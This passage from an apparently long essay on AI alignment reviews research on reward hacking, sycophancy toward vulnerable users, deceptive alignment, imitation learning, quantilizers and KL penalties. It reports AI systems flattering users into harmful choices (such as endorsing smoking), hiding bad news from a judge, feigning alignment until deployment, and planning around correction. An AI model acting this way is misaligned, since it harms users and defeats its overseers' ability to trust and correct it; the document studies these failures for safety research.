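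*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, April 2026) reports a controlled experiment in which 11 chat models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, were trained on the approval of users simulated by another language model. Half of these users were *gameable*, meaning that they approved of advice that pleased them now but would harm them later. In one example, an aspiring fashion model who plainly wanted agreement asked whether to start smoking to stay thin. A trained chatbot called the idea smart and wrote "you'd be a fool not to try". When a stressed new parent sounded more cautious about smoking, the same chatbot suggested ways to relax without it.

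Eshuijs and colleagues measured how much more harmfully each model treated gameable users than other users. When the chatbot played a therapist and its instructions described the user's weaknesses, this gap tended to shrink as model size increased (rank correlation −0.84). But when it was a general assistant that had to infer vulnerability from the way the user wrote, the gap tended to grow with size, with a correlation of 0.81 for advice on risky behavior and 0.72 for political questions, where the harm was echoing the user's opinions.

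Eshuijs and colleagues then changed the risky-advice setting step by step to find the reason. Telling the chatbot that it was a therapist removed the link between model size and greater harm. Larger models approached the safer pattern of the therapy setting only when the two kinds of user also wrote in the same style. Larger models seem to have been better both at acting on an explicit warning and at detecting a wish for validation and giving in to it.

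In the therapy setting, the protection came from earlier safety training rather than size. Two models with 7 billion parameters and no such training behaved about as badly as the smallest chat models. The training method probably mattered too. Williams and colleagues collected 160 conversations at a time and trained on the ten best and ten worst, so a rare harmful reply that pleased its user could strongly influence the model. Eshuijs and colleagues compared five replies to the same message, so a model could learn a harmful habit only if its replies already showed that habit fairly often.

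A developer could not have predicted the results from the models' first replies. The Qwen models with 4, 7 and 14 billion parameters all began the therapy setting with no harm gap, but the 4-billion-parameter model ended with a larger gap than the two smallest models. Of seven existing safety tests, only a sycophancy test was a strong predictor, and only for risky advice. The models could also earn approval in harmless ways, such as asking the user questions, so the reward did not force them to do harm. The main limitation is that the users were simulated. When Eshuijs and colleagues had a second language model predict the same users' satisfaction, its predictions agreed poorly with the first model's, so the approval of real people might change models' behavior in other ways.

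### Whether a model that understands people can judge the work directly

Someone who rejects the first premise can accept all these results and blame them on crude scores. Modern language models already understand what people mean, and any of them could explain that a founder who wants a successful launch does not want invented refunds or flattery. If a capable model can recognize good work, the developer can train on its judgments instead of specifying the objective in advance.

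Some of the evidence above supports this view. The free-form judges detected that the medical answers had become longer and less accurate, which the rubrics largely missed. Each member of the panel agreed with medical and science experts about as well as experts usually agree with one another. The judge that Eshuijs and colleagues used to measure harm agreed with three human annotators nearly as well as they agreed with one another. Even Qwen2.5-7B, before any training, scored 0.75 on the medical rubrics when it could read the criteria first. Without the criteria, training with the weak verifier never raised its score above 0.38. So the model could already write what the criteria called for, but it lacked information about what would score well.

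But training uses only the score a judge model gives, not its understanding of what was intended. As with the few launch plans whose ratings were inflated, strong optimization can make a judge's rare mistakes matter more than its usual good judgment. Suppose that 94.9 percent of the assistant's replies honestly report bad news and score 0.7. Another 5 percent hide the news, but the judge catches them and scores them 0.1. The remaining 0.1 percent hide it well enough to fool the judge, and score 0.9. The judge understands that the founder wants to hear bad news, and it is right about 99.9 percent of these replies. A standard form of optimization multiplies the probability of each reply by $e^{\beta r}$, where $r$ is its score and $\beta$ is the strength of optimization, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. At $\beta = 10$, the replies that fool the judge make up less than 1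 percent of the total. At $\beta = 40$, they make up about 76 percent.

The best evidence for this reply comes from Wen and colleagues' human evaluators, who knew that they wanted correct answers. Training on their approval still produced wrong but convincing answers. If better understanding makes a judge harder to fool, it may also help a learner predict what the judge wants to hear, as larger models did with validation-seeking users. Judging a plan also takes more than knowing what the founder wants. The lenient verifier treated false claims as bad, but it hadn't read the contract it needed to check them against.

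Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) also argue in *AI Finds A Way* that models trained on internet-scale data still exploit flawed objectives, and that the models' abilities can make the problem worse. They collected 26 accounts of surprising behavior from across machine learning, most told by the researchers involved. Because they chose the accounts for being surprising, the collection can show that such behavior still occurs but not how often.

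None of these experiments tests the objection in its strongest form. Doing so would require training a model against the best available free-form judge, with access to the relevant facts, and then having independent experts examine the results. In the rubric studies, the strong judges detected the decline in replies from models trained on another model's scores. If a developer trained on the strong judges' scores instead, the model would begin to learn to exploit their mistakes too. The strong verifier held up much better than the weak one, so an even better judge might leave errors too small to matter on many everyday tasks. That is still an extrapolation from models of at most 32 billion parameters, mostly answering single questions.

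It is safer to keep the best judge model out of training and use it only to check the results. A developer who trains ten assistants and keeps the one the judge scores highest is still selecting to some extent for the judge's mistakes. But by the best-of-n formula, choosing one of ten independent candidates amounts to a KL divergence of only about 1.4, so the judge should remain informative for a while. The founder could similarly have an adviser who never rates the assistant's replies review its work once a month.

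## Imitating people: how safe it is and how far it can go

An imitation learner is trained only to act like the people in its training data, so it has no reward to exploit. That makes it a good test of Cotra's third and fourth premises, that staying close to human judgment lowers the risk of a bad outcome and that it limits what the learner can achieve.

### Why a good copy of a person should be safe

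Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, argue that an advanced learner trained only to imitate humans would very probably not cause human extinction. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few people would let everyone die if they had it. A learner that did both would be imitating people very badly, which an advanced imitation learner presumably would not do. All its optimization is directed at being indistinguishable from humans, so anyone who predicts a catastrophe has to explain how it could fail so badly at that.

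The same reasoning applies to smaller disasters. An assistant that copies human assistants may forget to confirm the caterer, and may pad an expense claim about as often as they do. It is unlikely to seize the company's bank accounts to guarantee a successful launch, because nobody in the records it learned from did that.

Cohen and Hutter answer six arguments that imitating people is unsafe. In one of them, made in 2019, the AI researcher David Krueger argued that "do this as well as possible" is often a simpler idea than "do this as a human would", and that learners tend to favor simple explanations. If some of the recorded human actions happen to look optimal, the system might learn to act optimally in such situations, and the optimal way to achieve almost any goal may include taking control of everything that could interfere with it.

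Cohen and Hutter reply that a learner has to explain all of its data, and the theory that people act like people in most situations but like perfect planners in a few is more complicated than the theory that they always act like people. The recorded actions also don't look like perfect planning. Someone who wants her paper accepted may spend hours on the wording, but she doesn't try to take over the world to guarantee it. This reply assumes that the learner compares complete explanations, which a neural network may not do. A network might first learn to plan toward goals and only later learn how lazily and cautiously people plan, and in between it could plan without those limits.

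Evan Hubinger and colleagues described *deceptive alignment* in 2019. In the version that Cohen and Hutter discuss, training produces a network containing a planner with its own goal. The planner works out that it is in training and that training would change it if it imitated people poorly. So it imitates people well until its developers deploy it, and then pursues its goal. Hubinger and colleagues were writing about reinforcement learning and claimed only that this could happen.

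Cohen and Hutter doubt that such a planner would form the necessary beliefs. It exists only because it helps predict human behavior, which doesn't require it to believe that it is a program on a computer that will later affect the world. They also doubt that it would survive training. To imitate well, the network must contain a part that computes what a human would do. During training, the planner only has to approve that part's answer every time. A fixed "yes" would work equally well, so training should gradually replace the planner or put its parameters to better use. Cohen and Hutter admit that this argument is not conclusive, since it depends on how the network is built.

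Their conclusion has two limits. Records of human behavior come from people who lacked the power to dominate everyone else, so they provide little evidence of what people would do with it. Some would probably abuse it, even if they stopped short of causing extinction. The argument also covers only pure imitators. Cohen and Hutter regard long-term planning agents trained by reinforcement learning as a serious danger, and commercial assistants get reinforcement learning on top of imitation. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that penalizing such an assistant for departing from an imitator does not reliably keep it safe.

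### When the learner cannot match the person

The argument also assumes that the learner can imitate well. In Arbital's *Against mimicry*, Christiano grants that an imitator that never does anything its user wouldn't do would rule out most catastrophes in a simple and robust way. But he worries that people and machines have different abilities. Even a machine that is superhuman in many respects may be unable to reproduce everything a person does, and then it is unclear what the best imitation would be.

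His example is a sharper version of the block-stacking problem he raised about skilled overseers. A person stacks blocks in about three seconds and succeeds in 95 percent of attempts. In the other 5 percent, the pile collapses after the second block. A robot needs ten seconds to stack the blocks, but it can also knock the pile over in a way that looks almost exactly like the human's failure.

If the robot always stacks slowly, it never does what the person does, but if it always knocks the pile over, it matches her 5 percent of the time. The KL divergence of its behavior from hers is infinite for slow stacking and $\ln(1/0.05)$, or about 3, for knocking the pile over. A slow tower would also let anyone trying to tell the two apart identify the robot with certainty. By all three standards, the best imitation is to knock the pile over every time, although the trainer would much prefer a slow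 tower.

An assistant could face the same problem. Suppose human assistants get a new delivery date from a late supplier in 95 percent of their phone calls and end up arguing in the rest. If the learner can't improvise on the phone, it could still get the date by patiently exchanging emails. But the humans in its records never used email for this, and the learner may find the arguments easier to reproduce than the successful calls.

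Christiano concludes that imitation doesn't guarantee "it won't do anything I wouldn't do." The learner's behavior depends on how it approximates a target it can't match. The failures in his example are harmless, since a robot that knocks over blocks is useless but not scheming. The example is therefore a stronger objection to the usefulness of imitation than to Cohen and Hutter's argument about extinction.

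His remedy, in Arbital's *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, is for the person to demonstrate the task in a way the learner can copy. The scheme is a game between Hugh, the human; Arthur, the learner; and Eva, a second AI that sees what each of them did and guesses who did it. Eva scores 1 for a right guess and −1 for a wrong one, and Arthur gets the opposite score. Hugh always completes the task, but within that limit he tries to make Eva mistake him for Arthur.

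Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* illustrates the effect with a video game. The human player sometimes collects a star, which the learner can't do, so Eva may learn that anyone who collects a star is human. The learner then chases stars to look human and scores very few points, though it could have matched the person's score by other means. Under Christiano's scheme, the person examines Eva's rule, stops collecting stars and keeps scoring points in other ways. Eva has to find a new rule, and the process repeats until she can't tell the two players apart or one of them gets stuck. In the supplier case, Hugh would give up the phone and get the new date by email.

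This game doesn't reward Arthur for results in the world. Only Hugh aims for those, so Christiano thinks a carefully engineered catastrophe is much less likely. He also writes that the scheme should make people less worried about a fundamental tradeoff between flexibility and safety.

However, the scheme can teach Arthur only what he and Hugh can both do in ways that Eva can't distinguish, which may be less than either can do alone. If Hugh can only walk and Arthur can only crawl, they have no shared way to move. Hugh also has to understand what Eva is looking for, which is harder when the task is running a launch than when it is collecting stars. Christiano would need another method, amplification, to raise Arthur from this shared level to his full ability.

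### How small errors add up

Even a learner that can match people at every step will sometimes slip. Suppose that in the situations human assistants get into, the learner makes a wrong choice with probability $\varepsilon$ at each decision. The chance that it has slipped by decision $t$ is at most $t\varepsilon$. If every decision from the first slip onward is bad, the expected number of bad decisions in a task of $T$ decisions is at most

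$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} t\,\varepsilon = \frac{\varepsilon\,T(T+1)}{2}.$$

Doubling the length of the task roughly quadruples this bound. Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell proved a quadratic bound like this for imitation learning in 2010. If the learner recovers immediately after each mistake, the expected number of mistakes is only $\varepsilon T$.

The table applies this to an assistant that makes 20 decisions a day and slips on one in a thousand. The values are exact for independent slips, and those for the full quarter are well below the bound of 1,621.

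| Period | Decisions | Chance of at least one slip | Bad decisions with immediate recovery | Bad decisions with no recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One day | 20 | 2% | 0.02 | 0.2 |
| One week | 140 | 13% | 0.14 | 9.4 |
| 90 days | 1,800 | 83% | 1.8 | 966 |

Most of the difference in the last row depends on recovering from mistakes, which an imitator may be bad at. Its records show what skilled assistants do in the situations they get into. Suppose the learner sends the supplier the wrong delivery address. The human assistants rarely did this, so the records contain few examples of how to fix it. The learner's next choice is therefore more likely to be wrong too, and may lead to a situation even less like those in the records.

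Ordinary imitation training also does little to remove rare slips. The training objective from the earlier comparison of methods adds up the log-probabilities of the recorded actions. A learner that gives a thousandth of its probability to something no human would do loses only $-\ln 0.999$, or about 0.001, per decision. It loses much more by giving too little probability to something humans often do, so training mainly pushes the learner to reproduce everything people do and only weakly discourages other actions.

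Ross, Bagnell and Geoffrey Gordon proposed a remedy called *DAgger* in 2011. The learner acts, the expert says what she would have done in each situation it reached, and those answers are added to the training data. The error then grows in proportion to the length of the task, as long as an expert could recover from the learner's mistakes without much added error. But someone has to go through those mistakes and say how to fix each one. Language models may need less of this because the writing they learn from often shows people correcting their mistakes and apologizing for them.

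Compounding errors make Cotra's third premise less secure on long tasks, because they take the learner into situations where nobody has checked how closely it resembles a person. Unrelated mistakes are unlikely to add up to a coordinated plan to take control, but the learner could easily pay a large invoice to the wrong company.

### What AlphaGo Zero learned without human games

Go provides an unusually clean comparison between copying people and learning without them. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues trained two neural networks of the same design. One learned to predict the moves in a large collection of amateur games. The other, AlphaGo Zero's, began with random play and learned only from games against itself. Before each move, AlphaGo Zero used the network to look ahead through 1,600 simulated continuations. Training then adjusted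 the network to match the moves the search favored and to predict who would win. Christiano had earlier proposed an amplification scheme with a similar loop.

The researchers tested both networks on professional games. The human-trained network predicted the professional's move 54.3 percent of the time. AlphaGo Zero's network did so 49.0 percent of the time after three days of training, and a larger version reached 51.3 percent after forty days. Yet the self-taught player defeated the human-trained one within its first 24 hours of training. It also predicted the winners of the professional games better, according to the error figures in the manuscript (0.177 against 0.207, where lower is better), although a sentence in the text says the opposite.

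After 72 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo Lee, the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol, 100 games to 0. A larger version trained for 40 days beat AlphaGo Master 89 games to 11. Master had won all 60 of its online games against top professionals. Master used nearly the same training method as AlphaGo Zero but started from human games.

These scores don't measure how much stronger AlphaGo Zero was than a pure imitator, because AlphaGo Lee and AlphaGo Master had both learned from self-play as well as from people, and Master also used some hand-designed features. The right comparison is with the human-trained network. Silver and colleagues chart its playing strength beside AlphaGo Zero's but don't give a figure for the gap in the text. That network had also learned from amateurs, so one that imitated only the best professionals might have done better.

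AlphaGo Zero's moves are better evidence for the fourth premise. During training, it rediscovered several corner sequences that professionals use, then came to prefer previously unknown variations. Human beginners learn capturing sequences called "ladders" early, but AlphaGo Zero learned them only much later in training. A learner that had to play like a human at each step would not have found the new variations.

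### Rewards from the user's life

Silver and Sutton extend this lesson beyond Go. They write that imitating humans "has not and likely cannot achieve superhuman intelligence" on many important topics. Developers have already used most of the human data good enough to improve a strong learner, or soon will, and existing data doesn't contain theorems and technologies that haven't been discovered yet. Silver and Sutton also think that adding people's ratings doesn't solve the problem, because relying on human prejudgement limits what a system can achieve.

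For assistants, they propose rewards drawn from the user's life. Besides the fitness agent, they imagine one that helps someone learn Spanish and earns its reward from her exam results. A single lesson may do nothing for her, or even set her back, as long as her Spanish improves in the end. They describe a system that optimizes on two levels, where the agent improves the measurements and the user's feedback corrects the choice of measurements. A little human feedback could then guide a lot of learning that nobody supervises.

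In *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Steven Byrnes goes through these rewards one at a time. An agent that earns reward for steps on a fitness tracker could strap the tracker to a paint shaker. An agent with five years to raise someone's Spanish results could steal money to hire tutors, or bribe the examiner. He calls the two-level design "a 100-dimensional snake pit". The user's feedback chooses among a hundred kinds of measurement and their combinations, but choosing well doesn't help if every combination is dangerous for a powerful agent to maximize. The feedback is also dangerous to maximize, because the agent could force the user to give it.

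In a podcast that Byrnes quotes, Silver says that an agent that responds to people's distress would change course long before it covered the world in paperclips, though he adds that much research remains to be done. Byrnes agrees that correction works today, when developers can train an agent, see what it does wrong, change the reward and try again. He expects this to fail once an agent can foresee the correction and plan around it. Neither side has experimental evidence about agents that capable. Byrnes's examples do not prove that every reward in the space is dangerous, but Silver and Sutton have not offered one that is safe to maximize.

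Byrnes also explains how imitation differs from reinforcement learning. When a language model sees in pretraining that the next letter is "a", training makes it more likely to write "a" in the same place, so it comes to do what it observes people doing. A reinforcement learning agent that watches a man queue for ice cream learns only that queuing leads to ice cream, and will queue if it wants some. It could likewise learn that kindness gets people to cooperate, and then be kind only while that is useful to it. Byrnes therefore treats a language model's apparent kindness as some evidence that the model is safe, with exceptions such as when users trick it or later training rewards performance. He would not treat a reinforcement learning agent's kindness as evidence of safety.

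He nevertheless agrees with Silver and Sutton that imitation will not be enough for the most capable AI, which will probably need long-term goals. He calls creative long-term plans that humans don't understand "good for capabilities, and bad for safety". Silver and Sutton agree that such plans are good for capabilities, but disagree with him about whether correction can deal with the danger.

### How an imitator can beat the people it copies

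A model trained to imitate people can surpass any one of them without inventing anything, because it can combine what different people know. Silver and Sutton themselves note that a single language model can write poetry, solve physics problems, diagnose illnesses and summarize legal documents. No one person can do all of that. If the founder's shipment gets stuck at customs, her assistant might identify both the tariff rule that caused the delay and the contract clause that requires the supplier to pay for it. A small company might never connect the two on its own, because a customs broker would know the rule and a lawyer would know the clause.

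Speed can also improve decisions if the learner uses the time it saves to consider more options. AlphaGo Zero's network had an Elo rating of 3,055 when it played its top-rated move without searching, and 5,185 with five seconds of search per move. A lead of 200 Elo points means winning about three games in four, so a lead of 2,130 means winning almost every game. However, the network had learned from search rather than from people, and the search relied on exact rules for what each move does and who has won. An assistant that considers a thousand ways to arrange a launch has no such rules, so it has to rely on its own estimate of which is best.

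Imitators can also remove their sources' mistakes, and this is the best-studied way for them to get ahead. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, begin by proving that simple copying can't do it. Suppose that $k$ experts contribute equally to the data in every situation, and that expert $i$ chooses action $y$ in situation $x$ with probability $f_i(y \mid x)$. A perfect imitator learns the average,

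$$\bar f(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} f_i(y \mid x).$$

The expected reward of a model that imitates several experts is the average of the experts' rewards, which can't be higher than the best expert's. If three human assistants handle supplier problems correctly 80, 70 and 60 percent of the time, a model that imitates them gets 70 percent right.

The result changes if the imitator favors its most probable action. Developers control this with a setting called *temperature*. At a temperature of 1, the imitator chooses each action with the probability it learned, and close to 0, it almost always chooses the most likely one. Choosing the most likely action amounts to taking a majority vote among the experts. This corrects mistakes that differ from person to person, but makes the imitator repeat a widely shared mistake almost every time. The table shows both effects with two invented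 decisions.

| Decision | Experts who choose correctly | Experts who make the most common mistake | Faithful copy is right | Copy near temperature 0 is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How to chase a late supplier | 55% | 15% | 55% | 100% |
| Which month to launch in | 30% | 60% | 30% | 0% |

Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on chess. From a database of about a billion online games, they selected those of players below a maximum rating and trained 50-million-parameter models to predict the next character in the written record of a game. They did not give the models the rules or show them the board. To measure each model's strength, they had it play 300 games against the chess program Stockfish. Near temperature 0, a model trained on players rated up to 1,000 played at about 1,500, and so did a model trained on players rated up to 1,300. At temperature 1, neither model surpassed the players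 it was trained on.

Most of the gain came from the small share of positions in which one bad move could decide the game. A weak player may play sensibly for thirty moves and then lose her queen. Other players seldom make the same blunder in the same position, so the vote removes it.

A third model, trained on players rated up to 1,500, did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to a lack of diversity in its data. The model may also be too small to play much better than 1,500 without seeing the board. Either way, the result doesn't support expecting the same gain from copying experts who are already very good. And a vote can choose only moves that some of the players make, so it can't produce anything like AlphaGo Zero's new corner sequences.

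### Learning from a weaker teacher

A model may also do better than its teacher because it already knows more. In 2023, Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI tested this by training strong language models on answers from weaker ones, as a stand-in for people who supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. They called the effect they were looking for *weak-to-strong generalization* and measured it with the *performance gap recovered*,

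$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student's score} - \text{weak teacher's score}}{\text{strong model's score with correct answers} - \text{weak teacher's score}}.$$

Suppose the teacher gets 60 percent of questions right and the strong model would get 90 percent after training on correct answers. If the strong model gets 75 percent after training on the teacher's answers, it has recovered half the gap.

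On standard language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when it learned from a far weaker teacher, a model at the level of GPT-2. Adding a training term that favored GPT-4's own confident answers over the teacher's raised this to nearly 80 percent. But on the task closest to judging an assistant's work, predicting which of two chatbot replies people would prefer, ordinary training recovered only about 10 percent.

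A 2024 theorem by Moses Charikar and colleagues helps explain the gain. It applies to a student that fits its teacher's numerical answers as closely as it can, and whose possible answers form a convex set that includes the correct ones. The student's mean squared error is then at most the teacher's minus the mean squared difference between their answers. If the teacher's error is 0.10 and the difference after training is 0.04, the student's error is at most 0.06. The gain comes from mistakes that the student can't reproduce, so a student flexible enough to copy every mistake would have the same error as its teacher.

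This matters for the founder because some of her mistakes follow a pattern. If she always rates reassuring messages too highly, a capable student can learn that habit as easily as her real preferences, while random slips in her ratings are much harder to copy.

In 2025, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues went further and trained language models on labels the models had generated themselves, chosen to be consistent with one another. On three tasks, including judging which replies are more helpful, this worked as well as training on the correct labels and better than training on labels from paid crowd workers. The method can only bring out concepts the model already has, so it won't help if what the founder wants isn't among them. It also can't identify which answer is hers when several are consistent.

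### How much of the limit remains

Cotra's fourth premise is too strong if it means that a learner close to human judgment can't outperform humans. Most of the work in the founder's quarter is familiar, such as answering mail on time, remembering what each supplier promised and not double-booking anyone. An imitator that works faster than a person, knows more fields and makes fewer careless mistakes could do all of this better than any human assistant, without doing anything people would find strange. Its advantage would be largest where human assistants fail because they are tired, busy or don't know something that another person does.

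The premise holds for mistakes that nearly everyone makes and for plans that nobody would think of. If every assistant in the records believes that a product like hers should launch in September, a vote among them will confirm it. They would need a real-world test or a better judge than any of them to find out that they are wrong. Christiano suggests that the demonstrators could use AI systems, so that the learner copies people who are more capable than any unaided human. He calls it an open question whether this could make full use of an AI's abilities.

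Nobody has measured how much of a personal assistant's potential value comes from plans of that kind. In Go, such plans were enough to beat programs that had themselves beaten the world's best players, but a small advantage decides a game of Go. A founder mostly needs a launch in which nothing important goes wrong, so a very reliable assistant with ordinary ideas may be worth more to her than a brilliant one she can't check.

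## Limiting how far a learner may depart from human behavior

A developer who wants a system to do better than the human assistants it imitates can start with a model trained to copy them, then let further training improve on it by a limited amount. The size of that limit determines where the learner falls between imitation and unrestricted search. Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues call the general aim *mild optimization* in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. A mild optimizer pursues its goal "without trying too hard" and stops once it has done fairly well.

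### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed the best-known method, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) announced. Her example of the danger is an AI that has to make money on the stock market and ignores whether it causes a crash. Her alternative, the *quantilizer*, ranks the actions a human might take by their proxy score, keeps the top fraction $q$, and picks one at random, with probability proportional to how often humans would take it. With $q = 0.01$, the founder's assistant could sample 10,000 replies that human assistants might send to a late supplier, rank them, and send a random one of the best hundred. Setting $q = 1$ gives plain imitation. As $q$ approaches 0, the quantilizer gets closer to always taking the highest-scoring action that any human would take.

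Let $D(a)$ be the probability that a human takes action $a$. The actions the quantilizer keeps have a total probability of $q$, so it must multiply each by $1/q$ to make them add up to 1. No action becomes more than $1/q$ times likelier than it was. For any measure of harm $c(a)$ that is never negative, the quantilizer's expected harm is therefore

$$\sum_a Q(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; \sum_a \frac{D(a)}{q}\,c(a) \;=\; \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{D}[c].$$

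Nobody has to know what $c$ is. The founder could not list everything she cares about, but if human assistants seldom damage the things she forgot, the quantilizer can't damage them much more often.

Taylor also proved that no other method gets more proxy reward with the same guarantee. If a learner raised an action's probability by more than a factor of $1/q$, the guarantee would fail if that action were the only harmful one. The learner gets the most proxy reward by giving the highest-scoring actions as much probability as this limit allows, which is what a quantilizer does.

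Suppose that human assistants cause a disaster in one decision in a million, and that the proxy scores of their actions follow a normal distribution. The table shows the benefits and risks of a smaller $q$. The last column assumes that the risk is independent for each decision.

| $q$ | Average proxy score, in standard deviations above the human average | Highest possible disaster rate per decision | Highest chance of disaster in 1,000 decisions |
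|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1% |
| 0.1 | 1.75 | 1 in 100,000 | 1.0% |
| 0.01 | 2.67 | 1 in 10,000 | 9.5% |
| 0.001 | 3.37 | 1 in 1,000 | 63% |

With each row, the risk per decision rises tenfold, and the improvement is smaller than in the row before. The cap also limits good actions and rules out any that no human would take. If human assistants cancel a late order and buy from a rival once in a thousand cases, a quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ can do so at most one time in ten, even when that would save the launch.

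*How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?* (Carey, 2019) describes the balance more exactly by splitting true performance into the proxy score and a hidden part that the proxy leaves out. If the hidden part is never positive and averages $-k$ for human assistants, then a quantilizer's true performance is, on average, at least its proxy score minus $k/q$. With the normal scores above and $k = 0.01$, this lower bound is 1.65 at $q = 0.1$, peaks at 1.94 near $q = 0.026$, and falls to −6.6 at $q = 0.001$. The founder would need to know $k$ to choose the best $q$, but $k$ is hard to estimate because it measures harms that nobody specified.

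The guarantee holds only if the proxy errs by overrating actions, not underrating them. Suppose some human assistants book a safety test for the product, which costs a week of sales and prevents injuries, and others skip it. The hidden benefits and harms may cancel out across human assistants, so that $k$ is zero. A quantilizer that ranks plans by sales will still mostly choose plans that skip the test. Carey proves that if the hidden part can be arbitrarily good as well as arbitrarily bad, only exact imitation has any guarantee.

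The figure of 9.5 percent also assumes that disasters come from single decisions. If a disaster takes three particular decisions in a row, the quantilizer can make each one 100 times more likely, and the whole sequence a million times more likely. A sequence that human assistants follow once in a million cases could then become routine. The quantilizer can prevent this by ranking whole quarters instead of single decisions. Human assistants have a 0.1 percent chance of disaster over the 1,000 decisions in a quarter, so with $q = 0.01$ the chance is at most 10 percent, including disasters that take several decisions. But the assistant is then only as good as a random choice from the best 1 percent of human quarters, which is excellent human work but hardly superhuman.

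Carey tested quantilizers on three simple games in which the proxy differed from the true score. In one, a simulated one-legged robot had to hop forward, and the proxy rewarded it for leaning forward. Reinforcement learning on the proxy made the robot lean until it fell over. The quantilizers beat reinforcement learning on the proxy in all three games. With $q = 0.01$, the hopping robot also did much better than a plain imitator, but the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitators in the other two games, including the pinball game, where Taylor's guarantee applied. A network trained on the top few demonstrations only approximates a quantilizer, and it has fewer training examples than an imitator.

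### Best-of-n selection and the KL penalty

Best-of-n selection gives the same protection as a quantilizer with less work. An action can be selected only if it appears among the $n$ samples, and the chance of that is at most $n$ times its original probability. Expected harm is therefore at most $n$ times the human level, as for a quantilizer with $q = 1/n$. A quantilizer multiplies the probability of every action above its threshold by the same factor, while best-of-n uses a larger factor the higher an action ranks, reaching $n$ only at the very top.

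Developers who train language models with reinforcement learning usually limit them with a *KL penalty*. Training maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}[R(a)] - \lambda\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0),$$

where $R$ is the proxy reward, $\pi_0$ is the model before this training, and $\lambda$ is the price of moving away from it. At the best policy, shifting a little probability from one action to another cannot raise the total. This means that $R(a) - \lambda \ln\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_0(a)}$ has the same value for every action, which gives

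$$\pi(a) \;\propto\; \pi_0(a)\, e^{R(a)/\lambda}.$$

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives this formula. It is the same reweighting that magnified a judge's rare mistakes in the earlier example, with $\beta = 1/\lambda$. At $\lambda = 0.1$, one extra point of reward multiplies an action's probability relative to the others by about 22,000.

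All of these methods reweight the original policy's possible actions, so none can produce an action that policy would never take. However, the KL penalty restrains only the average departure from the original policy and doesn't cap how much more likely any single action can become. The table compares the methods for the same normally distributed scores, with the KL divergence limited to that of the quantilizer. The last column assumes the worst case, in which the disaster earns a very high proxy score.

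| Method | Average proxy score | KL divergence | Largest increase in an action's probability | Highest chance of a one-in-a-million disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantilizer, $q = 0.01$ | 2.67 | 4.6 | 100 times | 1 in 10,000 |
| Best of 100 | 2.51 | 3.6 | 100 times | 1 in 10,000 |
| KL divergence limited to 4.6 | 3.03 | 4.6 | No fixed limit | 38% |

The learner with a KL limit scores better at the same divergence, but all of the divergence it is allowed can come from one rare action.

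### Errors with heavy tails

Whether the learner will use its permitted departure from human behavior that way depends on how large the proxy's rare errors are. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) study *heavy-tailed* errors, for which the chance of an error larger than $x$ falls more slowly than any exponential function of $x$. They prove that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the original policy, other policies can achieve an arbitrarily high average proxy reward while keeping the KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero.

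The proof moves a tiny amount of probability onto extremely overrated actions. Suppose a reward model overrates a fraction $1/x^3$ of ordinary replies by more than $x$ points. Errors above 1,000 points then occur in one reply in a billion. If training raises their frequency to 1 percent, the average proxy reward rises by about 15 points at a KL divergence of only 0.15. Replies overrated by more than a million points are rarer still, but raising their frequency to just one in 100,000 produces the same gain at a divergence of 0.0003. The quality of all the other replies stays the same, so the founder would see the reward climb steeply even though the assistant had learned nothing useful.

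Kwa and colleagues also identify conditions under which the penalty works. True quality rises without limit as developers relax the penalty, provided that the errors have light tails and do not depend on the true quality of a reply, and that quality itself has a light tail with no upper limit. Under slightly stronger conditions, they find a similar contrast between light-tailed and heavy-tailed errors for a learner that picks at random among all actions scoring above a threshold. A quantilizer with a very small $q$ is such a learner, so heavy-tailed errors can also leave it with no gain in true quality, though its cap on harm still holds.

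The tails of actual reward models therefore matter. Kwa and colleagues examined two open ones, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. When they scored 16,000 texts written by a chat model, the rewards looked roughly normal. Random strings of text gave an ambiguous result for the larger reward model. They also searched for strings that this model would overrate, but the best one was so improbable that using it in 1 percent of replies would require a divergence of 13 and raise the reward by about 0.02 points. Catastrophic failure of this kind seems unlikely for those models, although a stronger search might find worse errors.

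The theorem shows only that policies with this failure can exist, so training might not find one. A developer can also rule out the failure by limiting the reward. The rubric scores described earlier lie between 0 and 1, so changing 1 percent of replies can raise the average by at most 0.01. Kwa and colleagues point out that a limit can itself distort the goal. For example, an agent that trades stocks for a limited reward has no incentive to avoid a ruinous loss more than a large one.

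Their results do not explain the milder damage that Gao and colleagues measured. If reward models have light tails, errors that are independent of quality should not make replies worse, yet strong optimization did. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors are linked to quality, so that whatever earns undeserved reward also tends to make a reply worse. For instance, an assistant that pads its answers to raise its reward also wastes the founder's time. Light tails offer little protection against such errors.

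### Staying close to an imitator that is itself uncertain

Problems can come from the original policy as well as from heavy tails in the reward. The guarantees so far apply when departure is measured from what humans would do, but a developer has only a model trained to predict that. Cohen and colleagues argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that measuring departure from the model instead can undo the protection.

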